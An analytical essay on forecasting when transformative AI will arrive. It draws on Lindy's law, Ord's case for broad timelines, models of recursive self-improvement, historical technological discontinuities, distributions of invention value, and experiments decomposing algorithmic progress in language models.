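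Alexander thinks a new paradigm will be unnecessary as long as language models keep improving with scale. If they stop, he expects a replacement to take effect quickly. The transformer came five years before ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new paradigm could use the computing power they have already built. That would shorten the delay between an idea and its effects, and might also make those effects more sudden. *Foom and Doom 1* goes further, arguing that most of the work on a brain-like AI comes before it is relevant at all. A reader objected that developers could combine the new method with language models, which would produce useful hybrids along the way and make the transition more gradual.

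The number of missing insights is the hardest quantity to estimate. Alexander avoids counting them by asking how long a single big one would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event is about as long as the time since the last one. If the last one was T years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so by this rule an idea of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so an idea that big has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

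The same formula gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 81 years. Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound, because the field is growing so fast. But his calculation covers one missing paradigm, and Benson-Tilsen expects several missing ideas. A list of past landmarks can't show how many are missing, since it contains only the ideas that mattered for systems people have already built.

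Forecasters can at least specify what AI would fail to do if an idea were missing. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years language models probably would not invent many concepts that mathematicians found interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match existing models with 300 times less training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt calling it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

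*AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, credits the model with persistence. The model applied approaches that mathematicians already knew, assumed that Erdős was wrong, and kept going until it found a counterexample. The column adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. The result is strong evidence that language models do more than repeat what they have read. It is weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's first prediction, which was about inventing concepts, because a model can combine known ideas brilliantly without inventing a concept. It fits Demski's view well, because he expected a great deal from AI that combined existing knowledge and could check its results.

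The number of missing insights is therefore still a matter of judgment. A forecaster who thinks one and three are equally likely, and expects insights to arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year, gets a 17% chance of AGI within two years, a median of about eight years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 22 years.

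## The view that the arrival date is too uncertain for a narrow forecast

Toby Ord thinks forecasters who can't say how many insights are missing shouldn't plan around a best guess. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that the evidence is too weak to justify either short or long timelines, and that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His argument doesn't require progress to come in jumps.

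### Disagreement among experts

Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people give very different dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Three months later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the former Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who forecasts a narrow range of years must think that experts whose dates fall outside it are very unlikely to be right. But Ord says that if those experts are equally well informed, their judgment will turn out to be better about half the time.

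Many experts also have broad forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Spread |
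|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 | about 30% by 2035 |

The three are forecasting different things, so disagreement may not explain all of the gap between their medians. AI could match the best experts at desk work years before it doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

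Some of the disagreement is real, though, and more data on past progress would not have settled it. Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has since doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation. People with shorter timelines accept much the same revenue figures but expect AI to speed up its own development. Erdil thought this would require far more computing power and real-world data, and gave about a 10% chance that software progress would accelerate tenfold within a decade without much more computing power.

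### How ignorance of a rate makes a long tail

All these forecasts have long tails that extend well past their medians. One possible reason is that the forecasters don't know the hazard rate. Suppose transformative AI arrives randomly at a known, constant rate, like the insights in the previous section. If the median wait is 5 years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every 5 years, and the 90th percentile is about 17 years.

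Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know the rate, k, and describes their beliefs about it by an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 a year. Averaging the chance of still waiting after t years, e^(−kt), over the possible values of k gives

P(T > t) = ∫ 5e^(−5k) e^(−kt) dk = 1/(1 + t/5),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity.

| | Known rate | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within two years | 24% | 29% |
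| Median wait | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90th percentile | 17 years | 45 years |
| Mean wait | 7 years | infinite |
| Median remaining wait after ten years without arrival | 5 years | 15 years |

The medians are the same, but uncertainty about the rate makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. Very late arrival becomes more likely because the rate may be very low. This forecaster gives about a 10% chance that the rate is below 0.02 a year, which would make the median wait at least 35 years.

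The last row of the table shows how the forecast changes as years pass without arrival. Those years are evidence against the high rates, so after s years the median remaining wait is 5 + s years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) compares this to watching a radioactive atom with an unknown half-life. A year without decay doesn't make the atom more stable, but the observer has learned that it is probably one of the stable kinds.

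A minimum rate is one of two conditions that can remove the heavy tail. If the forecaster were sure that the rate was at least 0.02 a year, and had the same exponential uncertainty about how far it exceeded that minimum, the 90th percentile would fall from 45 years to 25. Ord shows that with any such minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential.

The second is a hazard rate that grows exponentially, which eventually becomes high even if it starts very low. A rate that grows more slowly, as a power of time, still leaves a heavy tail if its scale is unknown. If the rate grows by 10% a year and the median is still 5 years, the 90th percentile is about 20 years. Compute and research effort in AI have been growing exponentially, and the chance of success may have grown with them. But if that growth stops, as Demski thought it might around 2030, the long tail returns.

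Learning about the rate also shortens the tail. The blog post *The Lindy Effect*, which has the same title as Ord's paper, uses a gamma distribution to describe beliefs about the rate. The exponential distribution above is the special case with a shape parameter of 1. Raising the shape to 4 while keeping the median at 5 years cuts the 90th percentile to 21 years and makes the mean finite, at about 9 years. Mathematically, this higher shape represents the confidence of someone who has seen three more events of the same kind, but nobody has seen transformative AI arrive.

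Ord's own forecast has about as long a tail as this simple model. With an unknown rate and his median of 12 years, the model gives a 90th percentile of 108 years, compared with his 100. It gives a 29% chance of arrival within five years, compared with his estimate of about 20%. Kokotajlo's forecast has a shorter tail, between those the model would give for his median with a known rate and with an unknown rate.

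### When AI improves AI

A constant hazard rate poorly describes AI that helps to build its own successors. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a model in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Improvements arrive at random at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where A is software capability, and each improvement multiplies A by some factor. If ε is positive, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. Li and colleagues call the end of this period the explosion. They don't identify it with any particular level of capability, and the equations stop making sense at that point.

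The exponent ε equals λ − β, where λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For illustration, the researchers took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which gives ε = 0.39. They set the initial doubling time at about 4.5 months. If every improvement doubles capability, each wait is on average 0.76 times as long as the one before, and the waits total 19 months on average.

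| Effect of each improvement on capability | Average time to explosion (months) | 5th to 95th percentile (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Larger steps therefore make the date much less certain, but they do not give it a heavy tail, even if the step sizes are heavy-tailed. Li and colleagues showed that when the multipliers follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the explosion time has a gamma distribution, whose tail is roughly exponential. For a tail index of 1.2, the formula gives an average wait of 22 months, with a 5% chance of less than 8 months and a 5% chance of more than about three and a half years. The chance of waiting more than ten years is less than one in a million.

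A giant improvement can only bring the explosion closer. At most it reduces the remaining wait to almost nothing, so even very large jumps can't create a long delay. A long delay has to come from waiting for an improvement to arrive, and those waits are exponentially distributed. The longest waits usually come at the start, before the feedback has gathered speed.

Uncertainty about ε, by contrast, can make the mean wait for an explosion infinite. In a version of the model without randomness, the explosion comes after 1/(εg) months, where g is the initial growth rate. If a forecaster can't rule out values of ε arbitrarily close to zero, the wait has the same 1/t tail as the first section's example of an unknown speed. Li and colleagues illustrated this effect with a published 90% interval for the ratio λ/β, from 0.727 to 2.094. A distribution fitted to that interval gives a 74% chance of an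 explosion. If one happens, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

This long tail applies to the explosion, which is not the same as the arrival of transformative AI. When ε is zero, there is no explosion, but capability still doubles every 4.5 months, so it grows a thousandfold in under four years. Even at the bottom of the published interval, where progress keeps slowing down, the equation without randomness gives a thousandfold improvement in about 11 years and a millionfold improvement in about 87. Low returns to research therefore cause a very long delay in reaching a given level of capability only if that level is far above the current one. A forecaster has much better grounds for a long tail if they are also unsure how far away that level is than if they are unsure only of the returns.

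The model also begins when AI has already taken over the research, so it doesn't estimate how long reaching that point will take. It assumes that improvements are independent and never harmful, that ε stays constant, and that shortages of compute and data don't slow progress. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is. Li and colleagues say their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

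If new software takes any fixed time to be put to use, their model no longer produces an explosion, although growth is still extraordinary. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months. Ord (2026) similarly concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosion requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink toward zero. He considers this very unlikely, since training and testing a system can't be made instantaneous. He adds that even a steady tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

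Better measurement may not settle the matter soon. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about how research responds to capability, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Near the borderline, tiny differences have enormous effects, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Li and colleagues considered a much easier problem, in which an ideal observer sees every improvement and knows the initial rate and how fast it would accelerate. If improvements are 1% each, this observer needs 6.6 months on average to tell an explosion from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error, which leaves about ten months before the explosion. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs 17 months and has less than two left.

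Planning is difficult even when the model is fully known. With doublings, a response that takes a year to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that standard.

### Whether to plan for the early dates

Some people accept Ord's broad forecast but still think most effort should go into preparing for early arrival. They argue that each person can achieve more if AI comes soon, because few people are working on its risks now. Plans are also easier to design for existing companies and governments than for whatever replaces them, and early arrival is probably more dangerous because society will be less prepared. They add that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but a ten-year project is of little use if AI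 arrives in three years.

Ord agrees with much of this. In the Forethought essay he urges governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against early arrival. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because by then only crude emergency measures may be left.

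Ord thinks the specialists who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and begun to bet on it. Research fields, organizations and careers in government take years to build, but their effects can compound. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

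The leverage argument depends on the forecast. Suppose a quick project does 5 units of good if AI arrives within five years and 1 unit if it arrives later, while a slow project does nothing in the first case and m units in the second. With a 20% chance of arrival within five years, the quick project does 1.8 units of good on average, and the slow one is better if m is more than 2.25. With a 50% chance, the quick project does 3 units on average, and the slow one is better only if m is more than 6.

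So the two sides could agree on the leverage and still choose differently because they assign different probabilities. But a person's options often differ in value by more than the gap between 2.25 and 6. Someone with a rare chance to found a field may be right to take it even on fairly short timelines, while someone choosing between two ordinary projects should usually take the quick one. Ord's advice is mainly about the whole portfolio of work, which can cover both early and late dates even if no individual does. This is a good answer to the claim that *everyone* should focus on the early dates, but it doesn't show that specialists currently neglect the late ones, and Ord admits that he doesn't know the full range of their work.

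### Whether evidence should narrow the forecast

Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a broad forecast when nobody can tell which of them is right, but it becomes a weaker reason as evidence favors some of them over others. Erdil's forecast, for example, depended on AI revenue growing more slowly over time. If revenue kept growing at the earlier rate, his own extrapolation would give a date about eight years away. Someone who saw that happening should give his original median less weight, despite his expertise.

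The passage of time alone is a fairly weak test of timeline forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two experts who both assume a constant hazard rate, one with a median arrival time of 5 years and the other with a median of 20. After five years without transformative AI, the weight on the first expert falls only from 50% to 37%. Evidence about how AI is progressing could distinguish between the two forecasts much faster.

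But this evidence often doesn't measure what the forecasters disagree about. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They point out that this measures activity, not how much extra progress the activity produces. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizons, which could in principle become infinite while AI still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test, such as continual learning.

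Fast progress should still narrow a forecast, mostly by ruling out the late dates that assume very slow progress. The late dates that come from not knowing how capable AI must be are harder to rule out, because a system can improve quickly and still be far from the required level. A forecaster who keeps a 10% chance of waiting a century should therefore be able to say whether that 10% depends on slow progress or on uncertainty about the required level.

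Settling the question completely would take data like those we have on human lifespans. Ord notes that one person's survival to a given age barely changes an estimate of human mortality, because life tables already combine the lifespans of millions of people. No such table exists for transformative AI, so a forecaster has to rely on indirect evidence about how fast AI is progressing and how far it has left to go.

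## How often past technologies jumped, and by how much

Records of other technologies show how often a single advance ran far ahead of its trend, though no one can look up how many insights AI still lacks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collected such cases in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to treatments for syphilis.

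### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives many years before the earlier trend would have produced it. In its example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The study counts discontinuities of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

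Researchers also had to judge what the earlier trend was. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the British warships used for comparison had grown along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

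Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them much harder to find in fast-moving fields. A century of progress is a sevenfold improvement for a measure that improves by 2% a year, but a factor of about 10^30 for one that doubles every year. If a measure that doubles every year suddenly improved a hundredfold, the jump would equal less than seven years of progress, too little for the study to count. The absence of century-sized jumps in a fast-moving field is therefore weak evidence that its advances are small.

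### The ten largest clear cases

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of 10 years or more. There were 88 in all, 39 of them large, but most occurred in trends too noisy or sparse for a departure to be surprising. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

| Event | Measure | Discontinuity (years) |
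|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
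| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in cost. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average including development was $111,000. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, but that price covers only the explosive material, so the comparison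 somewhat overstates the relative cost of the nuclear bomb.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people had searched harder for cheaper explosives than for more power per kilogram, an explanation much like Christiano's argument about competition. This supports the gradualists only partly, because power per kilogram, which let one aircraft destroy a city, mattered more than cost in 1945.

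The size of the telegraph's jump depends on how narrowly message speed is defined. Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The first cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours and failed completely within six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time for a message of 140 characters. Grace notes that a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A broader measure of message speed would also have included telegraphs on land, which had been working for some time.

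Four of the ten events involve speed across the Atlantic, where a technology counts only once it can cover the whole distance. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about that of the fastest liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the trend if it had been able to cross the ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range was still too short, and when one flew across in 1919, sixteen years of improvement entered the record at once. Similarly, an unpowered missile can't reach another continent unless it is travelling at thousands of miles an hour. Grace thinks that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump.

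Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. A few years before the first bomb, physicists generally did not think one was possible. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction, so the bomb is an awkward example of the threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. It does support his more general point that a discovery can overtake a trend before most experts expect it to.

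Jumps were most common in measures of something other than a technology's main purpose. Trends in what the researchers call product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose had no large discontinuities. Some record-breakers were not useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and the Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians.

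The change in speed that often follows a jump can matter as much to a forecaster as the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Eleven years at the new rate would put the record as far ahead of the old trend as the jump itself had, which was equal to 140 years of progress at the old rate. Grace made this observation quickly and says it needs checking.

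### The share of progress that came from jumps

Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large robust discontinuity. Averaged across all 38, these discontinuities accounted for 14% of progress and 1.4% of new data points. In the 12 trends that had them, they accounted for an average of 38% of progress and 4.9% of new data points.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the distributions in the first section. If step sizes were exponential, the largest 1.4% of steps would supply about 7% of progress. For those steps to supply 14%, step sizes would have to follow a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.9. For the trends with a jump, the same calculation gives an index of about 1.5. Jumps still supplied 16% of progress when it was measured on a logarithmic scale. But the index estimates treat averages over short, dissimilar data sets as if they came from one large sample. Grace lists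 the actual distribution of step sizes as a question for future work.

The sample is also not random. AI Impacts offered the public a bounty for examples of discontinuous technologies and searched online for images of graphs showing abrupt changes. It gathered about ninety suggestions and left around fifty uninvestigated or unfinished. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies was instead biased against jumps.

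A deliberate search for jumps found no clear, large one in 26 of 38 trends, so the figures are informative even as an upper bound. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about one per thousand years in each trend. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

### A base rate from fifty technologies

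Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get around the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading a little about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample), including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium production.

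Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10% after rounding up. Where he could date the first big jump, it came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. From this he estimated that technologies that jump at all have about a 1% chance of jumping each year.

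The one-third figure is the least certain part of the estimate. Sempere took it from AI Impacts' finding that 32% of its trends had a large robust discontinuity, but those trends had already gone through several rounds of selection. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found seven technologies on both that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump. AI Impacts had confirmed three of them. Applying three sevenths to the 12 big jumps gives about five, or 10% of the sample again. With only seven cases, though, the share that AI Impacts would confirm could easily be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which would put the base rate between about 2% and 20%.

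Sempere included jumps he could not measure, because many important inventions lack good data. He thought AI Impacts' standard was too strict, since it excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press. The drawback is that nobody can check a jump without knowing which quantity jumped. He listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of a 1959 design that later made integrated circuits possible. Critics replied that this design was slower and less reliable at first, and that calculations per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate. Sempere also counted petroleum, whose use began to grow rapidly around 1850, but oil use can rise abruptly without any abrupt change in the cost of heating a home.

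Another reader thought that measured trends were the wrong place to look. The reader argued that a historian with enough archives can make the growth of large ships look continuous, but the Aztecs and Tokugawa Japan experienced it as a sudden change. This is a fair point about how prepared people will be, but it doesn't help much with predicting dates, because a foreign ship can surprise people even if shipbuilders have been improving ships steadily for centuries.

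The base rate also covers a technology's whole history, while the argument about AI concerns a particular period. If 10% of technologies ever make a large robust jump, and those that do have a 1% chance of making it each year, the chance of a first jump in a given 20-year period is about 2%. Counting all of Sempere's big jumps raises that chance to about 4%. For AI, he suggested a 30% chance of ever jumping and a 2% yearly rate, which gives 10%, but he admitted he had no principled method for choosing those numbers.

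### What inventions earn

Economists have more often measured the size of an invention by the money it makes. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions from companies and universities. The top tenth of inventions earned between 48% and 93% of total returns, compared with the 33% they would earn under an exponential distribution. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments should judge a technology program by its few big successes rather than by how many projects fail. They also concluded that returns will be quite unpredictable even for a large portfolio of projects.

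Shares like these show that returns are very unequal, but they are not enough to determine the shape of the tail. Under a Pareto distribution, the top tenth gets 48% of the returns if the index is about 1.5, and 93% if it is just above 1. A lognormal distribution gives the same two shares if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.2 and 2.8, respectively.

Silverberg and Verspagen estimated the shape of the tail from the largest observations alone. For most of their data, they used the Hill estimator, which takes every invention above some cutoff, divides its value by the cutoff, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. In a Pareto tail that average is 1/a, where a is the tail index. Their index of about 0.7 for financial returns means inventions above the cutoff are typically worth about four times the cutoff. With an index of 4, in the middle of their range for patent citations,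 a typical invention above the cutoff would exceed it by less than 30%.

An index of 0.7 implies an infinite mean, so it matters a lot whether that figure is right. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) asked the holders of German patents what their inventions were worth. The patents dated from 1977 and had been kept in force for the full term. A lognormal distribution fitted the high values better than a Pareto distribution did, and every lognormal has a finite mean and variance.

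Two distributions can give similar values for ordinary successes but different values for rare ones. The table below compares a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 with a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1. Values are shown as multiples of the value of an invention at the 90th percentile.

| Rarity of the invention | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 |
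| 1 in 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 | 65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 131 | 528 |
| 1 in a million | 1,036 | 34,440 |

A sample of 800 patents would contain about eight inventions above the 1-in-100 level and probably one or none above the 1-in-1,000 level. Almost all of the disagreement about whether progress is heavy-tailed concerns inventions too rare to be likely to appear in a sample of that size.

The same shortage of data limits the Hill estimator. If the true distribution were this lognormal, the estimated index would be about 1.1 using the top tenth of patents and 1.5 using the top hundredth. That rise would suggest the tail is not Pareto, but the top hundredth contains only eight patents, so the second estimate would have a standard error of about 0.5, which is larger than the rise. A test on all 800 or so patents that Sornette cites strongly rejected a power law, but this doesn't settle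 the shape of the tail, because a distribution can have a power-law tail and a middle of some other shape.

The exact tail of earnings has limited bearing on technical progress, because money is a poor measure of how much an invention improved performance. A drug slightly better than its rivals may take most of a market, and a patent on a minor part can be worth a fortune if every phone needs that part. The *Great Eastern* was a huge technical advance that lost money. Patent citations are probably closer to technical importance, though they also depend on fashion and on how crowded a field is. With a tail index between 3 and 5, the most-cited 1% would hold less than 5% of all citations, so citations give little support to the idea that a few inventions account for most progress.

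### How uneven ideas can produce steady growth

Suppose, even so, that the usefulness of new ideas does have a heavy tail. Economic growth could still be steady, as it does in a model by the economist Samuel Kortum that Jones explains. Each idea has a productivity drawn from a Pareto distribution with index a, and producers use only the best idea found so far. After K ideas, the best one is typically around K^(1/a) times the minimum. If the number of ideas tried grows at a rate g, the best idea therefore improves at an average rate of

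g/a.

If g is 4% a year and a is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. In any one technology, a new best idea appears every 25 years on average. Half of these ideas improve on the previous best by less than 41%, but one in a hundred is at least ten times better. Luck doesn't accumulate, because an exceptional idea is hard to beat, so a long wait usually follows. Even so, at any given time the luckiest 5% of technologies are at least a century of average progress ahead of the unluckiest 5%. But the average of 1,000 independent technologies would usually be within about a year of its trend. Jones averages over infinitely many sectors, which removes all the randomness.

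The same model helps to interpret AI Impacts' jumps. A new best idea raises the logarithm of productivity by 1/a on average, and the trend raises it by g/a per year, so the average improvement is worth 1/g years of progress. This doesn't depend on the tail index a, because a heavier tail makes the jumps larger and the trend steeper in the same proportion. If g is 4%, each technology would have a jump worth more than a century of progress about once every 1,400 years. That is not far from the rate AI Impacts found, though the 4% is only an illustration.

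But the model can't produce the nuclear jump. Even if a better explosive had come along only once a century, the chance that the next one would equal 7,000 years of progress would be e^(−70), or effectively zero. Either the logarithms of the step sizes are also heavy-tailed or, more plausibly, nuclear weapons came from a different distribution than chemical explosives. In the second case, nobody could have predicted the size of the jump from data on chemical explosives, however much they had.

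Jones's own model gets steady growth from thin-tailed ideas. It treats each idea as a recipe that combines existing ingredients, so N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and forty make about a trillion. If the quality of a recipe has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of a million is around 14 and the best of a trillion is around 28. Doubling the ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too.

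The two models differ in how many record-breaking ideas steady growth requires. In Kortum's, each idea is a large proportional improvement, so a constant number a year is enough. In Jones's, the improvements are small, so the number has to keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to favor Kortum's model. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patenting would have made economic growth eight times faster, which did not happen.

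Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, so Jones also looked at a count of breakthrough patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing each patent's text with that of earlier and later patents. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. On balance, this evidence favors many small ideas over a few large ones. But it covers the whole economy, and Jones acknowledges that his model has trouble with individual firms. The model implies that productivity differences between firms should shrink over time, so it needs another explanation for why large differences persist.

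In both models, growth is smooth partly because it averages over many technologies. Good and bad luck could cancel out in a similar way for transformative AI if it requires progress in many separate abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But if only one particular ability is missing, we can learn very little from steady economic growth about when that ability will arrive.

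## Whether AI's own progress has come in jumps

AI's own record is a more direct guide to AI progress than economic growth is. Researchers have published test scores and training costs for more than a decade, and most of the resulting curves are smooth. Yet one invention, the transformer, may account for most of the improvement in how developers train language models. The curves can still be smooth because the transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute.

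### Taking the training methods apart

Ho and colleagues (2024) compared published language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Comparing finished models can't show whether the improvement came from one idea or many. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by experiment.

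The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time. Each put an older version of one part back into a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. With an older activation function, the model needed 1.17 times as much compute. With an older way of encoding word order it needed 1.44 times as much, and with an older form of normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) 1.87 times. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made less than a 5% difference.

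Testing these parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Multiplying the individual estimates implies that a transformer with all four older parts would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits.

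They also compared the transformer with an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text in order and keeps a running memory. At this small scale, all the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76 times, which still left a 290-fold gap.

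### Why the gain grows with compute

Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained both designs at several sizes. Part of the loss, about 1.9 on their scale, remains however long a model trains. The rest fell as a power of the training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 C^(−0.067)

Early transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 C^(−0.089)

Suppose a transformer uses compute C, and an LSTM needs compute X to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal makes X proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The transformer's advantage, X/C, grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

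A second change, in how to divide extra compute between model size and training text, also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, guidelines by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times, was better. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

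| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the four older parts above | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

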